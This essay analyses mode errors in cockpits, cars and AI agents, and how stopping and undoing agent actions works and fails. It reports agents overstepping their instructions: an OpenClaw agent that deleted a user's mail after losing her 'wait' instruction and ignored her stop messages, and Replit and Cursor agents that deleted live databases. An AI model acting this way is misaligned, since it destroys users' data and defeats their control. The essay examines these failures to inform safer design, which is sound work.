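On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain ridge while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach called for a descent angle of about 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at the aircraft's speed, but the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet a minute.

The digits match because pilots set the descent with one knob on the autopilot's control panel, and a separate button determined whether the number was an angle or a vertical speed. The panel showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". It showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. A pilot who dialed in 33 while believing he was setting an angle would have seen nearly what he expected, and the aircraft would have descended about four times too fast.

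The French investigators considered it rather probable, but not certain, that the crew had either confused the two modes or set the wrong value. If the pilots confused the modes, they may have forgotten to switch modes or tried to and done it incorrectly. The investigators thought a fault in the panel highly unlikely. Many retellings go further than the investigation and present Strasbourg as a proven mode error.

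The crew also failed to notice the result, although the nose was unusually low, the speed was increasing and an instrument showed the true rate of descent. They had changed their approach late and were busy lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft for landing. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed in four digits, and "-3300" is much harder to mistake for "-3.3".

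### How well pilots track the automation

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied whether such confusion was common among pilots. For a 1992 paper, they collected reports from 135 Boeing 737 pilots about times when the automation had surprised them, and watched crews learning to fly the aircraft. They used these findings to design a simulated flight full of situations likely to cause trouble. Twenty experienced airline pilots flew it for a study published in 1994.

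The pilots managed the routine parts well but had more difficulty with unusual ones. In one test they had to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle was still controlling engine power, so it would push the throttle levers forward again if a pilot pulled them back without disconnecting it. Only four of the 20 pilots responded completely correctly. Some of the others could explain the rule afterward but had not applied it in time.

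Sarter and Woods later surveyed 167 A320 pilots, in work published in 1997, and tested 18 in a simulator, in a study published in 2000. Pilots again missed things the automation had done without direct instruction. In a 1995 article, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they explained why this had become harder to avoid. A simple device changes mode only when its user changes it, but cockpit automation also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or as a side effect of another setting. A pilot who remembers everything he pressed can therefore still be wrong about the current mode.

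Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to be difficult, so their results don't show how often pilots make mode errors on ordinary flights. But the pilots in the study flew that type of aircraft for a living, and the cockpit displayed the current mode. Showing the mode on a screen is therefore not enough to ensure that people know it.

### Feedback that reduces mode errors

Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton compared ways of making a mode more noticeable in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992). They used a text editor in which the same keys either inserted letters or moved the cursor, depending on the mode. Typing text in command mode or trying to give a movement command in insert mode counted as a mode error.

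In the first experiment, people changed modes with either the keyboard or a foot pedal, and the screen either did or did not signal the current mode. Both the pedal and the visual signal reduced errors, but the pedal reduced them more. It also made changing modes less mentally demanding.

The second experiment tested whether the pedal had worked better simply because it involved the foot. It compared a pedal that people held down for as long as they wanted to insert text with one that locked after one press, like Caps Lock, and released after another. People had a clearer sense of the mode with the pedal they held down. Sellen and colleagues concluded that a mode the user actively maintains prevents more errors than one the system maintains, because people can easily forget a setting they made ten minutes ago but not one they are holding in place with their foot.

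An agent's permission mode is the kind that users tend to forget, because it stays on until someone changes it. However, the experiments don't apply directly to agents. The participants changed modes often and could fix a mistake with a few keystrokes, whereas an agent user may change modes once a month and can't hold down a pedal throughout a task that runs overnight.

### Fiat Chrysler's shift lever

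A conventional automatic gear lever stays where the driver puts it, so the driver can tell by touch whether the car is in Park. Fiat Chrysler replaced this lever in some models, including the 2014 and 2015 Jeep Grand Cherokee, with an electronic one that sprang back to the center after every shift, so its position no longer showed the gear. Lights on the lever and the dashboard showed it instead.

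Some drivers got out believing the car was in Park when it was still in another gear, and it rolled away. This was a mode error because getting out is safe in Park but dangerous in Drive or Reverse. In 2016 NHTSA investigators described the lever as unintuitive, with poor tactile and visual feedback. The company recalled about 1.1 million vehicles worldwide that April, when it knew of 41 possibly related injuries. It said inspections of the vehicles involved had found no failed equipment, which is consistent with a mode error, where every part works as designed.

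In the recall, Fiat Chrysler added software that could prevent the car from rolling away, so the fix did not depend on drivers learning to read the lights. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Has the Most Keyless Ignition Related Deaths, But Takes no Action*, the software checked whether the car was practically stationary with the driver's door open, the seat belt unbuckled and the brake pedal released. Together, these conditions are good evidence that the driver is leaving, whatever gear he thinks the car is in.

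### One button with two ways to stop the engine

Push-button ignition removed another physical cue. The angle of a metal key shows the driver whether the engine is meant to be running, and in an automatic car the key won't come out unless the transmission is in Park. A button looks the same in every state. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) shows the new systems spreading from about 5,000 vehicles in the 2002 model year to more than 1.2 million in 2008. Some buttons needed only a tap and others a longer press, and on some cars the required time depended on whether the car was moving.

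On August 28, 2009, a borrowed Lexus ES 350 sped off the end of a highway near San Diego, killing four people. The driver had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years. A floor mat made for a different vehicle had apparently trapped the accelerator. Pressing the start/stop button turned the engine off at once when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold it down for up to three seconds when the car was moving. Nothing on the dashboard explained this. NHTSA's investigator listed the button among the "other significant factors" in the crash.

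The agency does not say in its account whether the driver pressed the button, so the crash shows a hazard but not necessarily a mode error. In a clearer case from 2007, a Toyota Camry in California accelerated out of control and hit another car, killing the other driver. The Camry's driver told investigators that he had pushed the power button several times. He didn't know that he had to hold it for three seconds.

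NASA engineers who helped NHTSA investigate unintended acceleration in Toyotas described how this happens. A driver turns off a parked car every day with a brief push of the button. In an emergency he falls back on that habit, but a brief push has no effect in a moving car, however often he repeats it. He has to hold the button down, which he has probably never practiced and may never have heard of. Like the Baron pilot who reached for the flaps, he makes a practiced movement, but he presses the right button.

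Carmakers required the longer hold so that a driver who bumped the button or reached for something else wouldn't accidentally turn off the engine at speed and lose power assistance for the steering and brakes. But the hold also made it more likely that a driver trying to turn off the engine would fail.

#### Leaving with the engine running

Drivers also walked away from cars that were still running or not in Park. Some people died in their homes from the fumes of cars left running in attached garages. Many drivers reasonably assumed the fob in their pocket was the key, but legally the key was an electronic code that could remain in the car after the driver left with the fob.

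The manufacturers' own staff could be just as confused. The Safety Record's *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*, which draws on internal documents from a lawsuit against Fiat Chrysler, describes 47 customer complaints about keyless ignition. The company gave a substantive answer about how the system worked in 17 cases, and 12 of those answers contained errors. Some staff wrongly told customers that the engine would eventually shut itself off. In a separate exercise, 77 employees rated the warning sounds in seven competitors' cars. They concluded that even the best-rated car's chime was not effective. Some commented that they didn't know what it meant or wouldn't notice it if distracted.

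These documents come from one company and were selected by a publication of Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that had campaigned for stricter rules. People who had a problem are also more likely to complain. Still, it is hard to blame inattentive drivers for 12 wrong answers out of 17, because the agents had time to look up the answer and some cited the owner's manual.

### NHTSA's half-second proposal

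In early 2009, months before the Lexus crash, a Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) committee of members from carmakers and suppliers began work on a voluntary recommendation for keyless ignition. Some members relied on their companies' private studies but did not share the data with the group. The recommendation, published in January 2011, let carmakers choose how long a driver must hold the button to stop the engine of a moving car, from half a second to two seconds. Two or three presses in a row also had to stop the engine.

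NHTSA used parts of it in the rule it proposed that December, but rejected the range because "standardization is not achieved by allowing a window of operation." Under the proposal, a driver would hold the button for at least half a second to turn off the engine, whether the car was parked or moving, and the engine would have to stop within one second of the initial push. Elsewhere in the notice, in the draft wording, that second starts at the end of the half-second hold, so a driver might have had to wait up to a second and a half.

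The idea was that a driver who held the button for half a second every time he parked would use the same movement in an emergency on the highway, without having to remember a special rule. NHTSA also rejected designs in which the button shifted a moving car into neutral and left the engine running, because a driver who tries to stop the engine expects it to stop. Systems that prevented drivers from turning off the engine while the car was moving would have become illegal.

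The half-second hold was a compromise between the risks of accidental and failed shutdowns. NHTSA thought it was long enough to prevent most accidental shutdowns and short enough for drivers to tolerate every day, and asked for data comparing the two risks. It did not apply the hold to starting the car, because some cars started with a tap as short as 0.06 seconds and drivers would not accept a longer wait. So the same button would still have worked differently for starting and stopping.

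#### Objections to the proposal

The agency admitted that its evidence was unusual for a safety rule. It relied mainly on complaints from vehicle owners, which are not a random sample and are mostly not investigated. Its usual crash databases couldn't identify failed shutdowns and didn't cover rollaways in driveways or fumes in garages. NHTSA argued that the technology was spreading quickly and that the changes would mostly be to software, so preventing one serious injury in three years would justify the cost.

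Safety groups agreed with a uniform stop but questioned the details. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies objected in its *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking; Anti-Theft and Rollaway Standard* (2011) that no human-factors testing showed half a second to be the best time. (The letter is dated ten months before the proposal it answers, so the year is presumably a mistake for 2012.) Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2012), also called for a study of driver behavior and suggested using the same press for starting and stopping, to strengthen the habit.

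The sharpest disagreement was over repeated short presses. NHTSA left them out because it believed drivers press the button repeatedly only when their usual brief push fails. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that impatient people press elevator buttons repeatedly even though they know how elevators work, and that some panicking drivers would do the same. It asked for both methods to work. That seems safer unless accidental repeated presses are common, and neither side offered data on that.

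Carmakers opposed the proposal, according to the Safety Record, and accused NHTSA of not doing enough research to justify it. They also feared that its loud warnings to drivers who left a car running or out of Park would annoy customers. This account comes from the carmakers' opponents, and the objections were not specific to the half-second hold.

#### What became of the proposal

NHTSA's *Agency Requests for Approval of a New Information Collection(s)* (2012) describes a planned driving-simulator experiment with about 135 people, two-thirds of them new to keyless ignition. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would run it and ask participants what had led to their errors. NHTSA's *Proposed Information Collection Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget* (2012) records that the only public comment came from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an industry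 group, and that NHTSA changed its plans in response.

The rule then stalled. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to require keyless cars to shut off automatically after idling for a set time, which addresses poisoning in garages but not a runaway car. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) lists the shutoff work under the same rule number as the 2011 proposal. It mentions research on idling times but neither the half-second hold nor the simulator experiment. The agency planned to publish a revised proposal in summer 2025 but had not done so by November 25, when several senators complained about the delay in a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2025).

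The Safety Record reports that push-button ignition was standard on 91 percent of new vehicles in 2019. NHTSA's *Keyless Ignition Systems* advises drivers to check the owner's manual for how their vehicle works in normal and emergency situations, which a driver can't do in a runaway car.

### Permission modes in agents

Like the state of the car, an agent's permission mode changes the result of the same user action. The table below groups the mode names in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation by what each mode does.

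| Product | Asks the user | Leaves routine decisions to an automatic reviewer | Acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Manual | Auto | Skip |
| ChatGPT Work, desktop app | Ask for approval | Approve for me, also called Auto-review | Full access |

The two sets of modes are similar, but none of the names match. A user who knows "Skip" from Cowork has to work out that "Full access" is its nearest equivalent, and neither name refers to approval prompts. "Skip" could mean skipping a task, and "Full access" sounds like it describes which files the agent can open.

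Defaults also differ between products. Someone who moves from Codex, where the automatic reviewer was off by default, to Cowork, where Auto is becoming the default, may expect prompts that never appear. A changing default can have the same effect within one product, since two Cowork users may see different behavior that neither chose.

How long a mode lasts matters as much as its name. Each scheduled task in Cowork has its own mode, so the mode a user sees in a new conversation may not apply to the report her agent prepares on Mondays. Approvals also vary in how long they last, as with OpenAI's website approvals. The user has to keep track of settings that vary by task and conversation and that she may have chosen weeks earlier.

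Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a clearer example of a product that shows its mode. Its 2025 documentation describes a keyboard shortcut that cycles through several modes and a line at the bottom of the window that indicates when the agent will accept file edits automatically or only make plans. Users can also choose the starting mode for new sessions. The line is the kind of visual signal that helped in Sellen and colleagues' first experiment, but it has the weakness that Sarter and Woods found in cockpits, because users have to look at it and interpret it.

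Some settings also change as a side effect, as modes do in aircraft. A Cowork user who chooses "Always allow" when prompted about one email may think she is approving only that email, when she is changing the rule for all later ones.

#### The same request in two modes

Suppose a Cowork user types, "Send Dana the March invoice." Her contacts include Dana Reed, a client, and Dana Ruiz, her accountant. She means the client, but the model writes a tool call to email the accountant. Her email tool is set to "Needs approval".

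In Manual mode, the harness holds the tool call and shows her an approval prompt. She sees the wrong surname, rejects the call before the email is sent, and corrects the agent.

In Auto mode, the same tool call goes to the automatic reviewer, which may well classify an invoice to an existing contact as harmless. If it does, the harness sends the email without asking her. The "Needs approval" label does not prevent this, as Anthropic's documentation now explains.

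Her request was equally vague both times, but she would get a chance to correct it only in Manual mode. If she believes she is in Manual, she has little reason to type the full name, because she expects to check it later. The mode error happens when she presses Enter, and the message goes to the wrong inbox even though nothing has malfunctioned. The opposite error is usually less harmful. A user who thinks the agent is in Auto may leave for lunch and come back to find it waiting for her approval.

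### When a question looks like an instruction

Many agents share a text box with an ordinary chatbot, and people who have spent years asking chatbots questions are used to pressing Enter without consequences. "Can you cancel my gym membership?" might be a question about the contract or a polite request to end it. A chatbot without tools can only reply, so the user loses nothing if it misunderstands, but an agent connected to her email could write to the gym. Even within ChatGPT, a user who had learned in chat mode to expect a prompt before it used Gmail would have been wrong to expect one in agent mode.

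An unwanted action is a mode error only if the user misjudged the system's state. The journalist whose Operator agent bought eggs had asked it only to find some. He may have known that it could make purchases, in which case the agent overreached but he made no mode error. To identify a mode error, an investigator needs to know what the user expected the system to do, and an account of the agent's actions usually can't show that.

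Unlike an ignition button, which can't tell a panicked push from an accidental one, an agent can also ask the user what she means, for example, "Do you want me to cancel it, or just check the terms?" This could catch an error she doesn't know she is making. But she can't rely on the model to ask every time, as she could rely on a fixed rule in the harness, and she may learn to expect a question that doesn't come.

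No published study appears to have measured how often lay users of agents make mode errors. Michael and Roesner tested settings rather than people, and the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected come from press reports, which seldom record what mode a user believed the agent was in. The link from cockpits and cars to agents is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because agents share the conditions that caused trouble elsewhere: one action can have several effects, the state is easy to forget, and users get little feedback before the action takes effect. Sarter and Woods's simulator study of pilots and car owners' complaints to NHTSA cannot establish how many agent users make these errors or how much harm results.

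## How stopping an agent works and fails

An agent's work can involve the user's phone, the computer that runs the harness, a mail company's servers and several helper agents, and a stop command has to reach all of them. It may not reach every one, and a user who sees the word "Stopped" usually can't tell which ones it reached.

### From the user's decision to the last effect

If an agent clearing out newsletters also starts deleting letters from the user's landlord, she won't know to stop it until she notices. How soon she notices depends on how much of its work the agent displays. Wang and colleagues describe a person who asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.

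She then has to find the control, which may be a button, a keyboard shortcut or a typed command. It may also be on a different device from the one in her hand. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps, has several stop controls. Typing "/stop" in the chat ends the current session, while the command "openclaw gateway stop" on the computer shuts down the whole program. According to a guide on allthings.how, people commonly confuse the two when an agent seems to hang.

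The signal must also reach the harness without waiting behind the work it is meant to interrupt. Hardware engineers face the same problem. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, part of the manual for a program that drives small positioning motors, describes a stop that skips the queue. An ordinary request would wait for the motor's current command to finish and arrive too late. Even this stop can't interrupt a move to a set position once the motor has received the order.

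The harness must also decide whose stop commands to accept. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), people without permission could trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases in March 2026. A stranger who can halt an agent is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but checking the sender can also lock out the owner. OpenClaw ignores commands from accounts that aren't on its approved list, so "/stop" has no effect when even the owner sends it from an unlisted account.

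Whether the harness can stop the current tool call depends on where the call is. The harness can discard a call it hasn't sent yet. If the call is a program running on the user's own computer, the harness can usually end it, though the program may already be halfway through its work. If the call has gone to a mail service or a bank, the harness can only stop waiting for the answer, and the service may carry out the request anyway. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, which covers a similar agent, lists this among the limitations.

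#### Helpers, background commands and scheduled jobs

An agent may split a large task among helper agents. By default, one OpenClaw session can have five active helpers, and these can start helpers of their own, up to five levels deep. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat cancels the whole tree of agents and clears any messages waiting for the agent. A narrower stop request, which other programs can send, leaves the helpers running.

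When that narrower request covers a whole session, the harness cancels waiting messages before it ends the active work, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. Otherwise the next message could start a new task in a session that was only partly stopped.

Commands that the agent has deliberately put in the background keep running even after a full stop. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to end these by asking the agent to kill them, so someone who has just lost confidence in the agent has to rely on it again. Scheduled jobs also have to be cancelled separately, since stopping today's conversation doesn't cancel a report scheduled for next Monday.

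#### Telling the user what happened

An essay on the engineering blog tianpan.co argues that a user who stops an agent should see a list of what it did, what the stop interrupted, what is still in progress and what the user can undo, instead of the word "stopped". The harness can produce this list only if it logs every tool call before sending it. The model's own record is unreliable because it may show an action as complete when the outside service did something else.

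OpenClaw's replies have improved but remain far from this. In early 2026, after a successful stop, it reported that it had aborted the agent and how many helpers it had stopped. It now also reports how many helpers it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete stop as an error. It does not count the emails or files those helpers handled.

### Enforced stops and stop messages

An enforced stop goes to the harness, which then blocks further tool calls whatever the model writes. A stop message goes to the model as more text to process. Like any instruction to the model, it isn't guaranteed to work, because the model has to receive it, interpret it as an order to stop and write no further tool calls.

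OpenClaw users type both kinds into the same chat box. If the whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list, the harness halts the agent. Any other message goes to the model, and OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains when the model receives it. If the agent is making tool calls one after another, the current call finishes and the harness skips the rest before delivering the message. If the model has requested several calls at once, all of them run first. So if a user writes "leave the landlord's letters alone" while ten deletions are running at once, all ten still go through.

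That is the default setting. Two other settings hold the message until the agent has finished the whole task, which is too late for a request to stop. A fourth makes the agent abandon its current work when any new message arrives. OpenClaw's developers warn that a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped, even if the request has reached the model.

Stop messages are still useful because people often want to correct an agent without halting it. "Use my work address instead" would be hard to express with a button. But a user in a hurry can't see which kind of stop she has sent. This is close to a mode error, since the same box and Enter key have two different effects depending on the exact wording of the message.

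### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an OpenClaw agent running on her Mac mini. The agent had handled a small test inbox well, so she asked it to look at her real one and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her account and screenshots on his blog.

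Her instruction existed only as text in the conversation. A model can process a limited amount of text at once, and the emails an agent reads count toward the same limit as the user's instructions. Yue's real inbox was big enough to reach that limit, so OpenClaw shortened the earlier conversation, a step engineers call compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which makes the file smaller but loses detail. According to Yue, compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing out her mail.

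She sent four messages in about three minutes. The table compares them with the stop phrases in OpenClaw's code before and after an update that month.

| Time | Yue's message | Stop phrase before the update? | Stop phrase after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
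| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she had killed all the processes on the computer, in messages quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

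OpenClaw's older code, shown in a change titled *Agents*, probably explains why the messages failed. It halted the agent only if the entire message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. It ignored capitalization but not punctuation, so even "Stop!" would have gone to the model. Readers told Yue afterward that a plain "stop" would have worked. This explanation is inferred from the code, because her account doesn't establish which version she was running or how it delivered ordinary messages. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. But someone watching an agent delete her mail has no obvious reason to expect "STOP OPENCLAW" to fail when "stop" would work.

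When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This answer is weak evidence against her explanation about compaction, because her question had just restated the instruction.

Accounts of the damage also differ. Wang and colleagues write that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted", but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The agent reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. People can usually recover archived mail, and trashed mail for a while, so the permanent loss may have been much smaller than Wang and colleagues' account suggests.

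#### What the developers changed

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added 14 stop phrases, including Yue's last two messages, and made the harness ignore trailing punctuation. The developers' tests at first specified that "do not do that" should not stop the agent. By the time of the release notes, OpenClaw (2026) had made it a stop phrase and added stop words in languages including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. OpenClaw dated the finished version February 25, two days after Willison's post.

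The harness still compares the whole message with a list. OpenClaw's published list doesn't include "Please don't do that", so that message would go to the model. Looser matching would catch more emergencies, but it would also halt the agent by mistake more often, for example when a user gives it a task such as "Stop my newsletter subscriptions". By September 2026 the published list had gained "halt" and lost "wait", one of the original six words. GoClaw's default list contains only "STOP", and its owner can change the phrase or turn the feature off. A stop phrase learned on one agent may therefore fail on another, or on a newer version of the same agent.

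A later change, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, addressed the lost instruction. Users can keep permanent instructions in a file, and after each compaction the harness puts chosen sections of it back into the conversation, by default "Session Startup" and "Red Lines". An instruction that the user only types into the chat, as Yue did, can still be lost.

Even a restored rule is only text, which the model may not follow. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions. If Yue's harness had held every deletion until she approved it, the rule would have survived compaction because it would have been enforced outside the conversation.

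### What factory machines do

Industrial machinery has long had rules for stopping, including ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops. The stop must be available at all times, start with a single human action, and override the machine's other functions. The button stays engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must allow a person to restart the machine without restarting it automatically. The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protections, not a substitute for them.

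IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

**Category 0** immediately cuts power to the moving parts. The nearest equivalent for an agent is killing the harness or cutting its network connection, as Yue did. This doesn't depend on the model following a stop instruction, so it is the right choice when the agent is out of control. However, it stops the agent regardless of what it was in the middle of doing.

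Suppose an agent is moving $600 from a user's savings account to her checking account through a payment app. One tool call withdraws the money into the app, and a second pays it out. If she kills the harness between the two calls, the $600 stays in the app. Her rent payment due that night may fail, and no software will be running to show her why. If she kills the harness after the second call is sent but before a response arrives, she won't know whether the money reached her checking account.

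A **Category 1** stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. An agent's harness would refuse all new work, finish the transfer or return the money, record the result and then close the agent's access. This takes longer, perhaps several seconds if the bank is slow, and the agent takes at least one more action after the user tells it to stop. If the transfer was the mistake, finishing it makes things worse. The developers therefore have to decide in advance which pairs of actions belong together and whether to complete or reverse them. They also need to set a time limit after which the harness cuts off the agent regardless, because a hung connection could otherwise keep the stop from ever finishing.

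**Category 2** is a controlled stop that leaves the power on, so the machine can resume quickly. The equivalent for an agent is a pause. The agent makes no tool calls but keeps its place in the task and its access to accounts. This suits a user who wants to check something. It would not qualify as an emergency stop, because a software fault could restart an agent that still has access.

Cutting power stops a motor from driving a machine, but heavy parts may keep moving, and a controlled stop with powered brakes can halt the machine sooner. Similarly, killing the harness leaves the agent's earlier requests running on other companies' computers. It also requires access to the harness. Yue could run to her Mac mini, but a Cowork user whose task runs on Anthropic's servers depends on the control the company gives her.

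The rule about resetting is relevant to agents because they can restart themselves in ways a user may not expect. In February 2026, as Willison noted, Cowork skipped a scheduled task if the app was closed at the time, then ran it automatically when the user reopened the app, so a user who quit the app to prevent the task only postponed it. OpenClaw can resume helpers that a restart has interrupted, but it does not resume helpers that the user has explicitly stopped.

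### What a slow stop costs

An agent keeps acting while the user looks for the control and while the signal travels. If it works at a steady rate, the cost is easy to estimate:

extra actions = action rate × (finding time + signal delay)

If an agent deletes two emails a second and the stop signal takes two seconds to work, a user who finds the control in one second loses 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 more emails. Taking six seconds to find it raises the loss to 2 × (6 + 2) = 16. These figures are illustrative.

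A standard name and position for the stop control could help users find it faster, but it would not shorten the signal delay, which depends on the harness and the network. In this example, even a user who found the control instantly would lose four emails. The benefit also depends on how fast the agent acts. If an agent places one order every 30 seconds, cutting the time to find the control from six seconds to one prevents an extra order only about one time in six.

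Between 6:01 and 6:03, Yue messaged her agent three times to stop it, with no effect. That is about two minutes, far longer than anyone should need to find a stop button. Her agent's speed isn't known, but at one deletion a second, it would delete 120 emails in two minutes.

The formula fails when one tool call affects many items. One command in Yue's screenshots had a note to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Stopping the agent just before such a command saves all of those emails, but stopping it just after may save none.

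#### A database gone in nine seconds

Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent doing a routine job for the company PocketOS in Cursor, a program for writing software. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for software, that PocketOS had for managing internet domain names. The token could also be used to delete live data, though nothing indicated this. The agent took about nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which its live service relied on, and all the backups stored at the same level.

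The slower user in the example above would need eight of those nine seconds to find the control and send the signal. That leaves one second to spot the deletion in a stream of routine output, understand it and decide to act. The database may also have been deleted well before the ninth second. No stop control, however prominent or standardized, could realistically have saved the data.

Protection against the deletion had to be in place beforehand. A token limited to domain names would have prevented it, an approval prompt could have delayed it, and a backup out of the agent's reach would have allowed the data to be recovered. A faster stop button helps with damage that accumulates over many actions, such as emptying an inbox, but does very little against a single destructive command.

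### Pause, stop, cancel and revoke

Products use these four words loosely, but users need each one to mean something different. The table lists proposals for what each control should guarantee and what it should leave unchanged.

| Control | What it should guarantee | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No new tool call starts until the user resumes the task | The task, its progress and the agent's access |
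| Stop | The task ends, and neither the agent nor its helpers make further tool calls for it | Finished actions, access to accounts, other tasks and schedules |
| Cancel | One named item, such as a waiting message or a scheduled job, does not run, or the user learns that it was too late | Everything else the agent is doing |
| Revoke access | The outside service refuses every later request that relies on the permission | Requests it has already accepted, and the agent's access to other services |

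A pause should last until the user ends it. An agent that resumes by itself after ten minutes would surprise someone who had paused it to find her landlord's phone number. A fare that an airline is holding may expire during a pause, so the harness should warn the user about any such deadline.

"Cancel" is the most ambiguous of the four. A user who presses it while her agent is booking a trip may want to end the agent's task, or she may want the airline to cancel a ticket the agent has already bought. In OpenClaw, the word can also apply to a single waiting message, and canceling that message leaves the agent's current work running. Naming the item on the button, as in "Cancel Monday's report", would remove most of the ambiguity. The protocols that connect agents have cancel messages that a standard could build on.

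Revoking access is the only one of the four that still works when the harness fails. In principle, someone in Yue's position could open her Google account settings on her phone and remove the agent's permission to use her mail. The program on the Mac mini would keep running, but Gmail would refuse its requests. Finding the right menu might take a minute, in which time an agent making two deletions a second could delete 120 emails. Some services also issue access tokens that work until they expire, so revoking access may not take effect immediately. Even if a new session has no access, an older one might still have it. Michael and Roesner found that an old Cowork session kept its permission to use a folder.

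The essay on tianpan.co suggests that pressing stop should withdraw the agent's permission to act, and that tools should check this permission before each action instead of once at the start. A tool call that arrives after the user has been told that everything has stopped would then fail. For an irreversible action such as sending an email, the tool would prepare the message and check again just before sending it. However, developers would have to build this extra step into every tool, and many outside services offer no way to prepare an action without carrying it out.

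The essay also recommends testing a stop at every point in a task, because pressing stop after the agent has finished doesn't show whether the control works. A stop is hardest to handle after an outside service has acted but before its answer reaches the harness. For example, the user might press stop when the airline has already sold the ticket but the harness has no record of the sale. An honest message at that point is "The purchase may have gone through", followed by a check with the airline.

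## How undoing an agent's actions works and fails

Stopping an agent leaves its finished actions in place. Whether the user can reverse them depends on what the agent did and what the harness saved beforehand.

### Which actions a user can reverse

A user can exactly reverse some of an agent's actions, such as archiving newsletters, but can only offset others. For example, canceling a hotel booking after the free-cancellation date returns only part of the money. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as emailing a landlord that his tenant is moving out. Once he has read the email, the tenant can only explain that it was a mistake.

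*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The paper adds two classes of actions: those that change nothing, such as a search, and those that are hard to recover from because a person or an outside process has to help, such as losing access to an account.

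They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can call and judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they labeled 115 (57 percent) irreversible and only 31 restorable. They wrote these draft labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools the draft labeled restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an outsider seeing a change. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the review gives no reason to think that exact restoration is more common than the draft labels suggest.

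A tool's name doesn't show whether its action can be undone either. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when a browser tab closes. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

### Four ways to build an undo

#### Snapshots and checkpoints

The harness copies whatever the agent is about to change and restores the copy if the user presses undo. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a whole project at one moment. The harness has to finish the copy before the agent acts and keep it out of the agent's reach, because deleting live data can also delete backups stored beside it, as happened in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, if the copy fails, the harness treats the edit as irreversible and holds it back.

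A snapshot can restore only what the harness copied. *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that Google's kit for building agents can rewind a session to an earlier request but does not restore outside systems. If the agent sent an email during the part that was rewound, the conversation no longer shows it, but the recipient still has it.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added someone else's change to a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's change in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both changes affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The files were small and artificial, and the researchers made the changes one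 after another, so the tests don't show what happens when two people type at once.

#### Action logs with inverse operations

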